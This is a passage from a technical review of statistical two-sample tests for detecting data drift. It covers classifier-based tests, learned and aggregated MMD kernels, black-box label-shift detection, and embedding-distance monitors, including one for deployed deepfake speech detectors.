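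$$\Phi\left(-z_\alpha + \frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{8d}}\right)$$

The formula for the accuracy test has the same form, with a larger constant under the root. For both tests, the data needed for a given power grow with √d, whereas learning an accurate classifier takes data in proportion to d. The test can therefore detect a shift long before the classifier labels individual inputs well. In the example above, an accuracy of 56% gave a power of 78%.

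The constant still matters when data are scarce. The accuracy test needs √π, or about 1.8, times as much data as the best test. Splitting the data contributes a factor of √2, and counting correct predictions instead of averaging the classifier's scores contributes √(π/2), or about 1.25. The 2016 paper's formula gives a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5, because its derivation uses the variance for n/2 held-out inputs, although the split leaves n/2 from each window, or n in total. In the paper's simulations, which used up to 600 dimensions, the power of the accuracy test followed the minimax power closely but stayed below it.

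These results apply to a linear classifier and a shift of the mean, with known covariance. Ramdas and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for unknown covariance and for nonlinear classifiers.

### Using the classifier's scores

Accuracy discards information because it treats an output of 0.51 the same as an output of 0.99. In the earlier example, the mean of a bell-shaped variable moves by half a standard deviation. If the best classification rule is already known, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 78 held-out inputs per window to reach 80% power when it counts correct predictions, but only about 50 when it compares average scores.

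Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, replace the predicted label with the logit, the logarithm of the odds that an input comes from the reference window:

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{1 - f(x)}{f(x)}$$

Their statistic is the average logit on held-out reference inputs minus the average on held-out current inputs. With equal windows, the logit ℓ(x) estimates log p(x)/q(x), where p is the reference density and q is the current density. If this estimate is exact, the expected value of the statistic is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. If the held-out windows are the same size, replacing each logit with its sign gives the accuracy test again, up to constants. Either statistic can be written as MMD with a kernel computed from the classifier. To get the p-value, the program shuffles the labels of the existing logits,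 so it does not need to retrain the network.

Cheng and Cloninger's logit test showed its clearest gain on a change in the tail of a distribution. The reference data were standard normal, and in the current data 8% of the values came from a narrow bump around 3. Each test used 100 held-out inputs per window, and the networks trained on another 100 per window. Over 20 training runs, the logit test had an average power of 78%, compared with 20% for the accuracy test. MMD with the median rule reached 19% on the held-out data alone and 47% on all the data. With the best kernel width, chosen after the results were known, it reached 57%.

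Cheng and Cloninger explain the advantage over accuracy by the sudden jump of the sign at the decision boundary, which adds variance. This can account for only a small part of the gap. For perfectly trained classifiers, their own calculation gives a ratio of signal to noise of 0.27 for the logit and 0.26 for its sign. A perfect classifier would predict "current" for about 9% of the current data and 1% of the reference data, an accuracy of 54%, and a permutation test on this accuracy would detect the change roughly three times in four. (The binomial test, with its threshold of 113 correct predictions out of 200, would detect it less than one time in ten.)

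Most of the loss must therefore come from imperfect training. A network trained on 200 inputs can rank them sensibly but still have its decision boundary in the wrong place. Adding the same constant to every logit moves the boundary and can make many correct predictions wrong, but it doesn't change the difference between the average logits.

The power of the logit test also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. For a simple shift of the mean, it had no clear advantage over accuracy, and MMD on all the data did better than both. On handwritten digits, where some of the current images came from a generative model, the logit test had the highest power throughout. In one run with 250 held-out current images, 100 of them generated, about 90 of the 100 images that the logit ranked as most suspicious were generated, compared with about 60 for the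 corresponding function from MMD.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) derives a similar statistic from the theory of optimal tests. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two known distributions uses the ratio of their densities. The classifier's odds equal this ratio multiplied by the ratio of the window sizes, so the density ratio can be estimated without estimating either density. The test averages the logarithm of the estimated ratio over one of the two windows. It uses all the data for training and retrains the classifier after every shuffle. A second version measures how much the estimated probability varies from input to input, because the probability would be constant if P and Q were equal.

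They report that their test becomes the most powerful one as the windows grow if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones uniformly over all inputs, a condition they call strong and artificial. They only sketch the proof, and it has a gap. They infer that two statistics become exactly equal because the difference between them tends to zero. The likelihood ratio is a good reason to choose this statistic, but the optimality claim remains unproven.

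In the experiments, the probability tests had more power to detect a mean shift in 100-dimensional data than accuracy tests with the same type of classifier. A random forest reached the minimax power when the shift was in a single coordinate, and a support vector machine came close when the shift was spread over all coordinates. MMD was among the best tests in both cases. Another experiment replaced one of 100 normal coordinates with an exponential one with the same mean and variance. With 200 inputs per window, the random forest had the most power, while MMD and the support vector machines failed to detect any difference.

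Two features of this comparison favour the probability tests. The accuracy tests used two-fold cross-validation, so each of their classifiers trained on only half of the data, and we can't separate the effect of having less training data from the effect of the statistic. Cai and colleagues also say that they could always find a classifier that made their test perform best, but an operator has to choose a classifier before knowing which works best. Retraining also makes the method slower. With 100 inputs per window in 100 dimensions and 200 shuffles, the classifier-based tests took between 8 and 16 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for MMD.

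### Can a large network separate any two samples?

When nothing has changed between the two windows, the classifier's accuracy on held-out data is 50% on average, however large the network is. If no input occurs in both windows, a large network can memorise every training label and reach 100% accuracy on the training data, but the memorised labels carry no information about new inputs. The common objection that a large enough network can separate any two finite samples, including two from the same distribution, therefore applies only to accuracy on the training data.

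A test can also measure accuracy on its training data if it retrains the network for every shuffle. The level stays correct, but a network that memorises everything reaches 100% on the shuffled data too, so the test can't distinguish the real windows from the shuffled ones. Ramdas and colleagues therefore conjecture that training accuracy is a worse statistic than held-out accuracy. Memorisation harms a test on held-out data only if it makes the network worse at recognising a real change.

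Cheng and Cloninger proved that the power of the logit test tends to 1 as the samples grow, if the network is large enough and training comes close to the best function it can represent. The proof does not show that gradient descent gets that close. For data on or near a lower-dimensional surface, the required network size and the error from limited data depend on the dimension of the surface.

Khurana, Cheng and Cloninger (2024), in *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis*, examine the training itself. They start from a network whose output is 0 for every input and train it by gradient descent on the squared error, with the label +1 for one sample and −1 for the other. The statistic is the difference between the network's average outputs on the two samples. With unlimited data, the function to be learned is

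$$f^*(x) = \frac{p(x) - q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

which is 0 everywhere if P = Q. Early in training, a network behaves approximately like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small change in the weights affects the outputs for different inputs. This kernel has characteristic patterns, its eigenfunctions, and the network learns some of them much faster than others. A large, smooth difference between P and Q usually consists of patterns that the network learns quickly. A subtle difference needs longer training or a larger network.

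The main result compares t⁻, the training time the statistic takes to reach a chosen value if there is drift, with t⁺, the time it takes if there is none and the network can only fit sampling noise. If f* contains enough of the quickly learned patterns, then with high probability t⁻ is smaller than t⁺ by at least a fixed margin. Training that stops between the two times detects the drift before noise can produce the same value. The theorem also covers a statistic computed on the training data, so held-out inputs are not needed to answer the objection, as long as training is short.

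The two times depend on P and Q, which are unknown, so an operator cannot calculate when to stop training. The fixed-kernel approximation also gets worse as training continues, and the bounds guarantee nothing when the difference between P and Q is small enough. The theorem explains why short training can work, but a permutation test on held-out data is still the practical way to control false alarms, and Khurana and colleagues use one in their experiments.

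In these experiments the data had 20 dimensions and two clusters. The change made the first two coordinates positively correlated in one cluster and negatively correlated in the other, so the overall mean and covariance stayed the same. The networks trained on 6,000 inputs per sample for up to 15 passes through the data, and the test used another 1,000 per sample. Power rose with the number of passes, and small networks also did fairly well after enough training. The test raised alarms much less often when there was no change. The experiments support the claim that networks can learn a difficult change quickly, but training ended too early to show the effects of training for too long.

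A flexible classifier can also find differences that are real but unimportant to the operator. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to distinguish photographs from the output of image generators. Classifiers trained on raw pixels were nearly perfectly accurate for every generator, however good its images looked, because every generator left a faint checkerboard pattern. A new image-compression setting could trigger a drift alarm in the same way.

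To fix this, they passed all the images through a ResNet-34, a network pretrained on a large collection of natural photographs, and ran the tests on its features. The results then distinguished good generators from poor ones. With pretrained features, the classifier also has less to learn from the windows, so more of the data can go to the test. But a classifier trained on these features cannot distinguish two inputs that have the same features, and the test will miss any change that leaves the distribution of the features the same.

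## Testing for drift with a learned kernel

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that can detect drift missed by tests on pretrained features, because its kernel compares the raw inputs as well as their features from a neural network. The method trains the network to maximize test power, so it learns the features that best separate the two windows. The test still uses MMD as its statistic and changes only the kernel.

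### Why a single kernel width fails

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset called Blob. P and Q are mixtures of nine small clusters in the plane, with the same centres. Every cluster is round under P, but under Q the clusters are ellipses whose shape and direction vary from one to the next.

Suppose the clusters have a standard deviation of 1 and form a three-by-three grid with neighbouring centres 10 units apart. The median distance between two inputs is then about 14, so the median rule sets the kernel width γ to 14. If one cluster changes from round to elliptical, with a correlation of 0.9 between its coordinates, MMD² between its old and new versions is about 0.00008 at this width and about 0.06 at γ = 1. The median rule fails here because it bases the width on the distance between clusters, while the change is inside one cluster.

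A narrow width solves only part of the problem, because a Gaussian kernel treats all directions alike. In a cluster that stretches towards the upper right, a good kernel would compare inputs differently along the long axis and across it. A cluster that stretches towards the upper left would need these two directions swapped. The Gaussian kernel and most other standard kernels are translation-invariant, so their value depends only on the difference x − y and not on where the inputs lie. An elongated kernel of this type would therefore suit some clusters and be wrong for others. Data with dense and sparse regions cause a similar problem, because dense regions need a narrower kernel.

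### The deep kernel

The kernel of Liu and colleagues is

$$k_\omega(x, y) = \big[(1 - \epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x), \phi_\omega(y)) + \epsilon\big]\, q(x, y)$$

Here φ_ω is a neural network that maps an input to a feature vector, and κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features. The network can stretch or compress the space differently in different places, so the similarity of two inputs can depend on where they are. The factor q, a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, keeps the similarity of two very distant inputs low even if the network gives them the same features. Training adjusts the network's weights, the widths of both Gaussian kernels, and ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The symbol ω stands for all of these parameters.

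The term with ε ensures that the kernel can distinguish any two distributions. Multiplying out the formula gives (1 − ε)κq + εq, and MMD² is linear in the kernel, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{k_\omega} = (1 - \epsilon)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\kappa q} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{q}$$

The first term is never negative, and the second is positive whenever P and Q differ, because q is Gaussian. The sum is therefore zero only if P = Q, even if training goes badly wrong. Some changes are still hard to detect. If ε is 0.01 and the change affects only the second term, MMD² is 1% of its value under an ordinary Gaussian kernel, and that value may already be tiny in high dimension.

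### The training objective

For two windows of n inputs each, Liu and colleagues match the i-th reference input with the i-th current input. For any two of these matched pairs, i and j, they compute a number H_ij, which is the sum of the two similarities within the windows minus the sum of the two similarities across them. The average of H_ij over all i ≠ j is their estimate of MMD². If P and Q differ, the estimate is approximately normal for large n. Its mean is MMD² and its standard deviation is σ/√n, where

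$$\sigma^2 = 4\left(\mathbb{E}[H_{12}H_{13}] - \mathbb{E}[H_{12}]^2\right)$$

The test raises an alarm when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r, which comes from the permutations. The probability of an alarm is then

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Without drift, n times the estimate converges to a fixed distribution, so r approaches a constant as the windows grow. The first term in the brackets therefore grows with √n, while the second shrinks. Take MMD² = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and r = 1. With 100 inputs per window both terms are 1, and the power is Φ(0), or 50%. With 400 inputs the terms are 2 and 0.5, and the power is Φ(1.5), or 93%. For large windows the first term decides the outcome, and the best kernel is approximately the one that maximises

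$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}$$

Maximising J works better than maximising MMD² alone. Multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD², σ and r by 100, so the test's results stay the same even though MMD² is larger. This scaling does not change J. A kernel whose MMD² is large on average but varies greatly from sample to sample also gets a lower J than one with the same average and less variation.

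P and Q are unknown, so the program estimates J from data. It adds a small constant λ to the estimated variance, because a variance close to zero would otherwise make a poor kernel look excellent. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Split each window into a training part and a testing part.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from both training parts, compute their features and kernel values, and estimate J.
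3. Adjust ω by gradient ascent to increase J, and repeat with new batches.
4. Fix the kernel and run a permutation test with MMD² on the testing parts.

As with the C2ST, testing on separate data keeps the level correct without retraining the kernel after every shuffle.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated J converges to the true J for all permitted kernels at once, so training on enough data finds the best kernel if there is a single best one and the optimiser succeeds. However, the constants in their bound are so large that it is uninformative for a network with 100,000 parameters at any realistic sample size. The proof also sets λ to n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 inputs, whereas the published algorithm uses 10⁻⁸.

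A related bound suggests that the training part of the data should grow roughly as (N√log N)^(3/4), where N is the total number of inputs. When N grows 100-fold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the training part should become only about 37 times as large, so a growing share of the data should go to the test.

### The classifier test as a special case

Cheng and Cloninger's logit test has an MMD form, and Liu and colleagues show that the ordinary accuracy test has one too. Suppose a classifier has a score f(x) that is positive when it predicts "reference". Define a kernel that is ¼ if both inputs have positive scores and 0 otherwise. Then

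$$\mathrm{MMD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Pr(f(x) > 0) - \Pr(f(y) > 0)\right| = \left|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where x comes from P and y from Q. For instance, a classifier that predicts "reference" for 60% of the reference inputs and 48% of the current inputs has an accuracy of 56%, and both sides equal 0.06. With the kernel f(x)f(y), MMD is instead the absolute difference between the average scores, which is the logit test.

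Both of these kernels compare the windows through one function, which training fixes before the test begins. With the deep kernel, training fixes only the representation. MMD then finds the function of the features that best separates the testing windows, and the permutation test accounts for this search. A C2ST also trains its network to minimise cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss, which is only a proxy for the test's power.

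Liu and colleagues varied the kernel and the training objective separately. The table gives power in per cent at the 5% significance level. The Blob task used 360 inputs from each distribution. The second task used 4,000 inputs from mixtures of two bell-shaped clusters in ten dimensions, where the change affected the covariance of one pair of coordinates. The Higgs task used 3,000 inputs, and the digit task used 400.

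| Kernel | Objective | Blob | Ten dimensions | Higgs | Digits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the score (accuracy test) | Cross-entropy | 83.5 | 47.2 | 25.7 | 64.6 | 55.3 |
| Score (logit test) | Cross-entropy | 94.2 | 58.5 | 39.9 | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Deep kernel | Cross-entropy | 90.0 | 30.2 | 38.4 | 80.3 | 59.7 |
| Score | J | 95.2 | 63.5 | 29.5 | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Gaussian on features only | J | 96.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 | 97.6 | 72.7 |
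| Deep kernel | J | 98.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 99.6 | 76.1 |

With features from a network trained to classify, the richer kernel had less power on average than the logit test. Training for J made more difference than the richer kernel did, although on the Higgs data it weakened the test based on the score. The deep kernel trained with its own objective had the most power on all four tasks, but its lead over the logit test was not statistically significant for Blob or Higgs.

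### Results on physics data and images

The Higgs task compares particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons with collisions that do not, using four measurements that carry very little information about the difference. In the digit task, P consists of real handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and Q consists of digits produced by a generative network. The last task compares photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set for image classifiers, with photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect new images from the same distribution. Classifiers are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, but an earlier test that used a classifier had found no significant difference between the two sets of images.

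| Task | Sample size | Deep kernel | Gaussian, trained width | C2ST, accuracy | C2ST, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 1,000 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Higgs | 5,000 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 59.2 | 44.7 |
| Higgs | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Digits | 200 | 55.5 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 23.4 |
| Digits | 400 | 99.6 | 36.3 | 64.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 and 10.1 | 1,021 | 74.4 | 31.6 | 45.2 | 52.9 |

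The deep kernel helped most on images, where differences in pixel values measure similarity poorly. On the four-dimensional Higgs data, a Gaussian kernel with a well-chosen width did almost as well, and slightly better with 1,000 inputs. For the photographs, each test trained on another 1,000 images from each set. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,021 images, so every repetition split all of them differently. The 74.4% is therefore a rejection rate over random splits of one small dataset and may not predict the power on new photographs.

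### Combining many kernels without splitting the data

These tests use only half of the data for the permutation test. In *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020) proposed using the full sample both to choose the kernel and to run the test, with a statistical correction for using the data twice. Their correction requires a faster but noisier estimate of MMD, so the test loses much of its power.

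*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2021) avoids choosing a kernel. Its test, MMDAgg, computes MMD on all the data with every kernel in a fixed collection, by default ten widths between half the smallest and twice the largest distance between the windows' inputs. It raises an alarm if any of the ten tests does. Each test needs a stricter level to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. MMDAgg uses a second set of shuffles to find the highest individual level at which no more than 5% of the shuffles trigger any of the tests. Tests with similar widths usually agree, so this level can be well above the 0.5% that a Bonferroni correction would set.

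MMDAgg has the correct level at any sample size, and Schrab and colleagues aggregated up to 12,000 kernels without losing power. They also prove that the test is nearly optimal for smooth differences between densities. In d dimensions, the smallest difference it reliably detects shrinks as N^(−2s/(4s+d)), apart from a very slowly growing factor, where N is the total number of inputs and s measures smoothness. For s = 1 and d = 100, halving that difference takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much data. Aggregation finds a suitable kernel width automatically, but detecting drift in the worst case remains as hard as it was with the Wasserstein distance.

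Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, merge the kernels into a single statistic, a soft maximum:

$$\mathrm{FUSE} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k} \exp\left(\lambda\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_k}{\sqrt{N_k}}\right)\right)$$

The sum runs over r kernels, and λ now controls how closely the result follows the largest term. N_k is proportional to the average squared kernel value in the pooled data, so dividing by √N_k puts all kernels on a common scale. With 20 kernels and 500 inputs per window, the soft maximum is at most 0.006 below the largest scaled value. If several kernels detect the change, they all contribute. The test needs only one set of shuffles.

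Biggs and colleagues also point out that any method may choose the kernels from the pooled data as long as it ignores which window each input came from. Shuffling leaves the pool unchanged, so the kernels stay the same for every shuffle and the level remains correct. This justifies the median rule and also lets an operator train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, on all the data and use its features in the test. These features may still miss the drift, because the autoencoder is trained without the window labels.

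On the CIFAR task, MMD-FUSE detected the difference in 93.7% of repetitions and MMDAgg in 88.3%, compared with 74.4% for the deep kernel. A single kernel with the median width reached 67.8%, more than twice the 31.6% of the Gaussian kernel with a trained width. The tests that did not split the data could use all 2,021 images from each set, and the extra data seem to have mattered more here than a better width, although the two implementations also differed.

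The deep kernel did better on photographs of galaxies as the number of images grew. There, 15% of the images in one sample showed a fourth type of galaxy, absent from the other sample. On low-dimensional synthetic data, the deep kernel was usually no better than a Gaussian kernel with a trained width. These results favour aggregated kernels when the windows are small or a standard kernel at some width can detect the change. Training a kernel is worthwhile when there are plenty of data and the change is hard to express in raw distances.

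### Work since 2025

*DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines training with aggregation. Zhou, Tian and colleagues found that adding kernels can reduce power when the test sums evidence from all of them. On Blob, some random sets of five kernels did better than the full set of 20. A second strong kernel adds little if it responds to the same feature of the data as the first, and a weak kernel mostly adds noise. MMDAgg is less exposed to this problem because a single kernel can trigger its alarm.

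The method trains several kernels together on one part of the data. Training maximises UᵀΣ⁻¹U, where U is the vector of the kernels' MMD² estimates and Σ is the covariance matrix of those estimates without drift, both scaled by the sample size. This favours kernels with strong signals that do not duplicate one another. On the testing part, the method removes the correlations among the estimates and keeps only the components that have the same sign as in training. Without drift, about half of the components pass this check by chance, but the significance level stays correct because the shuffled statistics go through the same selection.

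Zhou and colleagues report higher power than the deep kernel, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE on Blob, on real and generated digits, and on two versions of the ImageNet photograph collection. Removing either the joint training or the sign check lowered the power. In these experiments, training the kernels increased power enough to make up for the smaller testing sample.

Other recent tests replace the kernel but still split the data. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) trains a single separating function and finds, as Liu and colleagues did, that an objective based on the signal-to-noise ratio gives more power than a less direct one. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) derives the separating function from two generative models, each fitted to one sample. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) applies a deep kernel to a causal question, comparing the effects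 of two interventions. It reports much higher power than with fixed kernels but leaves the reuse of training data for future work.

### Computation and overfitting

As with ordinary MMD, the computation for all these kernel tests grows quadratically with the number of inputs. With 10,000 testing inputs per window, the table of similarities has 400 million entries and takes up 3.2 gigabytes at double precision. A C2ST needs only one score per input. MMDAgg requires the most computation at the testing stage because it repeats the calculation for every kernel and both sets of shuffles. Averaging over small blocks of inputs reduces the computation but also the power. Liu and colleagues found that, at the sample sizes in their experiments, the deep kernel took hardly any longer than a C2ST because running the network took most of the time.

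Small training samples are a more serious limitation. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) notes that they lead to a poor estimate of J and make the kernel overfit, so that it learns chance differences between the training parts. As with a badly trained classifier, this reduces power but doesn't cause extra false alarms. The Higgs result with 1,000 inputs shows that a flexible kernel may then gain little over a simple one.

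Drift monitoring makes the data shortage worse because the kernel must be trained on examples from the current window, and an operator who wants a quick alarm has few of them. Reusing the kernel from an earlier alarm saves data, but that kernel was trained to detect the earlier change and may have little power against a new one.

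## Detectors that read a deployed model's outputs and embeddings

A detector does not need to train on examples of the new data if the operator fixes its representation in advance. A fixed function φ turns every input in both windows into a shorter vector, and an ordinary two-sample test compares the two sets of vectors. The test can use the whole current window, so the detector can raise an alarm after a few dozen inputs. But the operator has to choose φ without knowing what the drift will look like.

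### Choices of representation

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training data vary most and describes each input by its coordinates along the first few. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 directions, which for CIFAR-10 photographs retained about 80% of the variance in the 3,072 pixel values. A detector that uses only these coordinates misses any drift confined to the discarded directions.

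A random projection needs no training data. Each new coordinate is a sum of pixel values with random weights, and in the sparse version most of the weights are zero. With D pixel values, a weight is non-zero with a probability of 1/√D, so each new coordinate combines about 55 of the 3,072 values. (The formula in the paper has 1/√D where it needs √D, which would give probabilities above 1.)

A detector can also use the compressed vector from an autoencoder. An untrained autoencoder has random weights, so it acts as a nonlinear random projection. Rabanser and colleagues found that it worked at least as well as a trained one when MMD was the test.

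If the operator already runs a classifier, a drift detector can use its outputs to represent the data without extra computation. The detector can compare the two windows with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class's predicted probability, using the Bonferroni correction. If only the predicted labels are available, it can use a chi-squared test to compare how often each label occurs in the two windows.

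An embedding is the vector of activations in one of the network's hidden layers, usually the last. The class probabilities are a function of this vector, so any drift that changes the distribution of the probabilities also changes the distribution of the embeddings. The drift may be harder to detect in the embeddings, because they often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Operators without a classifier of their own can take embeddings from a network pretrained on a broad dataset.

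The reference window should not contain the network's training data. Classifiers are usually more confident about inputs they were trained on, so comparing their outputs on training data with their outputs on fresh data can trigger an alarm even when there is no drift. Rabanser and colleagues therefore trained their networks on one part of the data and took the reference window from another.

### Black-box shift detection

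Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, worked out when a change in a classifier's predictions proves that the proportions of the true labels have changed. Their method, black-box shift detection (BBSD), needs only the predicted labels ŷ = f(x), so f can be any classifier. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The drift is a label shift, so the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same.
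2. Every class in the current data also occurs in the reference data.
3. The confusion matrix C, which contains the probability that f predicts class i for an input of class j, is invertible.

The prediction depends only on the input. If the inputs within each class keep their distribution, f therefore makes the same errors at the same rates as before. Adding up the predictions over the classes gives

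$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\, q(y = j)$$

The same equation holds for the reference data with p(y) in place of q(y). Subtracting one from the other, in matrix form, gives

$$q_{\hat y} - p_{\hat y} = C\,(q_y - p_y)$$

Because an invertible matrix maps only the zero vector to zero, the distribution of the predictions changes if and only if the distribution of the labels does.

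In the earlier pneumonia example, suppose the classifier reports pneumonia whenever the shadow appears, which is in 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the others. When the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 30%, the share of positive predictions rises from 17% to 31%. The operator can also calculate the new share of sick patients from the new share of positive predictions, as (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

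BBSD does not need an accurate classifier. A classifier that always gave the wrong diagnosis would work as well as one that was always right, because its errors are consistent. BBSD loses power as the rates at which the classifier reports pneumonia in sick and healthy patients get closer, and it fails if they are equal. To detect the rise from 10% to 30% with 80% power at the 5% level, a test on the true diagnoses needs about 59 patients per window. BBSD needs about 142 with the classifier above, and about 9,800 with one that reports pneumonia for 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones.

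The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest such value, which requires only labelled reference data. A classifier may never predict a rare class, which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix and makes it non-invertible. The operator can then use class probabilities instead of predicted labels, or merge the rare class with another.

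Lipton and colleagues removed a fraction of the fives from a reference set of handwritten digits, then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare a small network's predictions on the reference and new data. When they removed half of the fives, BBSD had more power than a fast version of MMD on the pixels, and nearly as much as a test on the true labels. Training the network for longer increased BBSD's power further.

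If the label-shift assumption fails, an alarm is still evidence that the inputs have changed, because the distribution of a fixed model's outputs can change only if the distribution of its inputs does. But the operator can no longer tell what caused the change. Suppose a new scanner darkens the images and raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 25%, while the share of sick patients stays at 10%. The share of positive predictions rises to 30.5%, and the calculation above gives an incorrect estimate that 29% of patients are sick.

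The absence of an alarm also becomes uninformative. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of sick patients to 30%, and a different scanner makes the shadow harder to see, so that the classifier reports pneumonia for only 45% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. The share of positive predictions stays at 17%, so a detector that tracks it misses both the epidemic and the loss of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues propose a check on the label shift assumption. The operator reweights the labelled reference data so that the classes have their estimated new proportions, then uses MMD to compare its features with those of the current window. If the assumption holds, any difference should be no larger than sampling error. The features must contain more information than the predicted label, because the weights are chosen to make the predicted labels match.

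### What a representation can hide

If the inputs have the same distribution in both windows (P = Q), so do their representations under a fixed φ, which means φ cannot create drift that is not in the inputs. However, φ can hide drift because many inputs share the same representation. For instance, a linear projection from 3,072 pixel values to 32 coordinates leaves at least 3,040 independent directions in which an image can change without changing its projection.

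The distribution of the class probabilities can stay the same even if every input changes. For example, suppose a classifier receives the two switches that always agree under P and always disagree under Q, but uses only the first. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 when that switch is on and 0.1 when it is off. The first switch is on half the time under both P and Q, so the classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1 equally often under both. No test on these outputs can detect the drift, however much data it uses.

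Such a drift can make a classifier wrong on every input. Suppose the correct label is the state of the second switch. In the training data the switches always agree, so a classifier that uses only the first one is always right. After the drift they always disagree, so the classifier is always wrong, with the same confidence as before.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct. They speculate that these are exceedingly unlikely to arise by accident, and they do not offer their method as a defence against attackers.

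Discarding information can make a test more powerful, because MMD with a fixed kernel loses power as unchanged coordinates are added. If only one coordinate has shifted, the drift is much easier to detect in a representation that keeps that coordinate and drops most of the others. If the representation drops the shifted coordinate, the drift can't be detected.

### Distances to class centres

A classifier's embeddings tend to form a cloud for each class, which a monitor can summarise by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance

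$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

measures how far an embedding z lies from the mean, relative to the spread of the cloud in that direction. If the standard deviation is 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a move of 2 units gives a distance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second.

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes DriftLens, a detector that uses means and covariances to compare whole windows. DriftLens first fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of all the historical data and another to those of each predicted class, and sets a threshold for the distance between distributions. It then fits distributions to each new window in the same way and raises an alarm if their distance from the historical ones exceeds the threshold.

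Comparing two normal distributions is quick because their means and covariances describe them completely. The Wasserstein distance W₂ between them, for example, has an exact formula:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2})^{1/2}\right)$$

Greco and colleagues report that DriftLens runs in at most 0.2 seconds. Its separate distributions for each class help the operator see which classes have changed. A window may contain few inputs of a given class, and a full-rank covariance matrix in d dimensions requires more than d embeddings, so DriftLens first reduces the dimension of the embeddings. DriftLens would miss a change in the shape of the embeddings' distribution that leaves the mean and covariance the same.

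### A monitor for deepfake speech detectors

In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) apply the Mahalanobis distance to single recordings. A deepfake speech detector classifies a recording as genuine or fake. The monitor takes the 1,024-dimensional embedding from just before the detector's output and computes the embedding's distance to the genuine recordings in the training data and to the fakes.

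The embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Dividing by a variance close to zero makes a tiny deviation look enormous, so the monitor replaces each covariance matrix with

$$\hat\Sigma = 0.1\,\Sigma + 0.9\,\lambda I$$

where λ is the average variance of a coordinate and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 2 and 0.0001. The average is about 1, so the adjusted variances are 1.1 and 0.9. A deviation of 0.1 in the second direction then counts as about 0.1 standard deviations instead of 10.

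Each of the two references has a threshold, the distance within which 95% of its own embeddings lie. If a recording is within the threshold of exactly one reference, it is in a trusted region and the system accepts the classifier's decision. A recording within both thresholds is ambiguous, and one outside both is novel. The system raises an alert for ambiguous and novel recordings and sends them for review.

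Prokeš and colleagues tested two classifier designs, AASIST and MHFA, each trained on one of two public collections, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. The test recordings came from the evaluation parts of both collections and from In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the share of fakes that the system would accept if it sent the same proportion of recordings to review at random.

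| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on | Alerts | Fakes accepted without monitor | Fakes accepted with monitor | With random alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHFA | 2019 | 2019 | 21.0 | 5.49 | 0.22 | 4.3 |
| MHFA | 5 | 5 | 81.1 | 17.29 | 0.00 | 3.3 |
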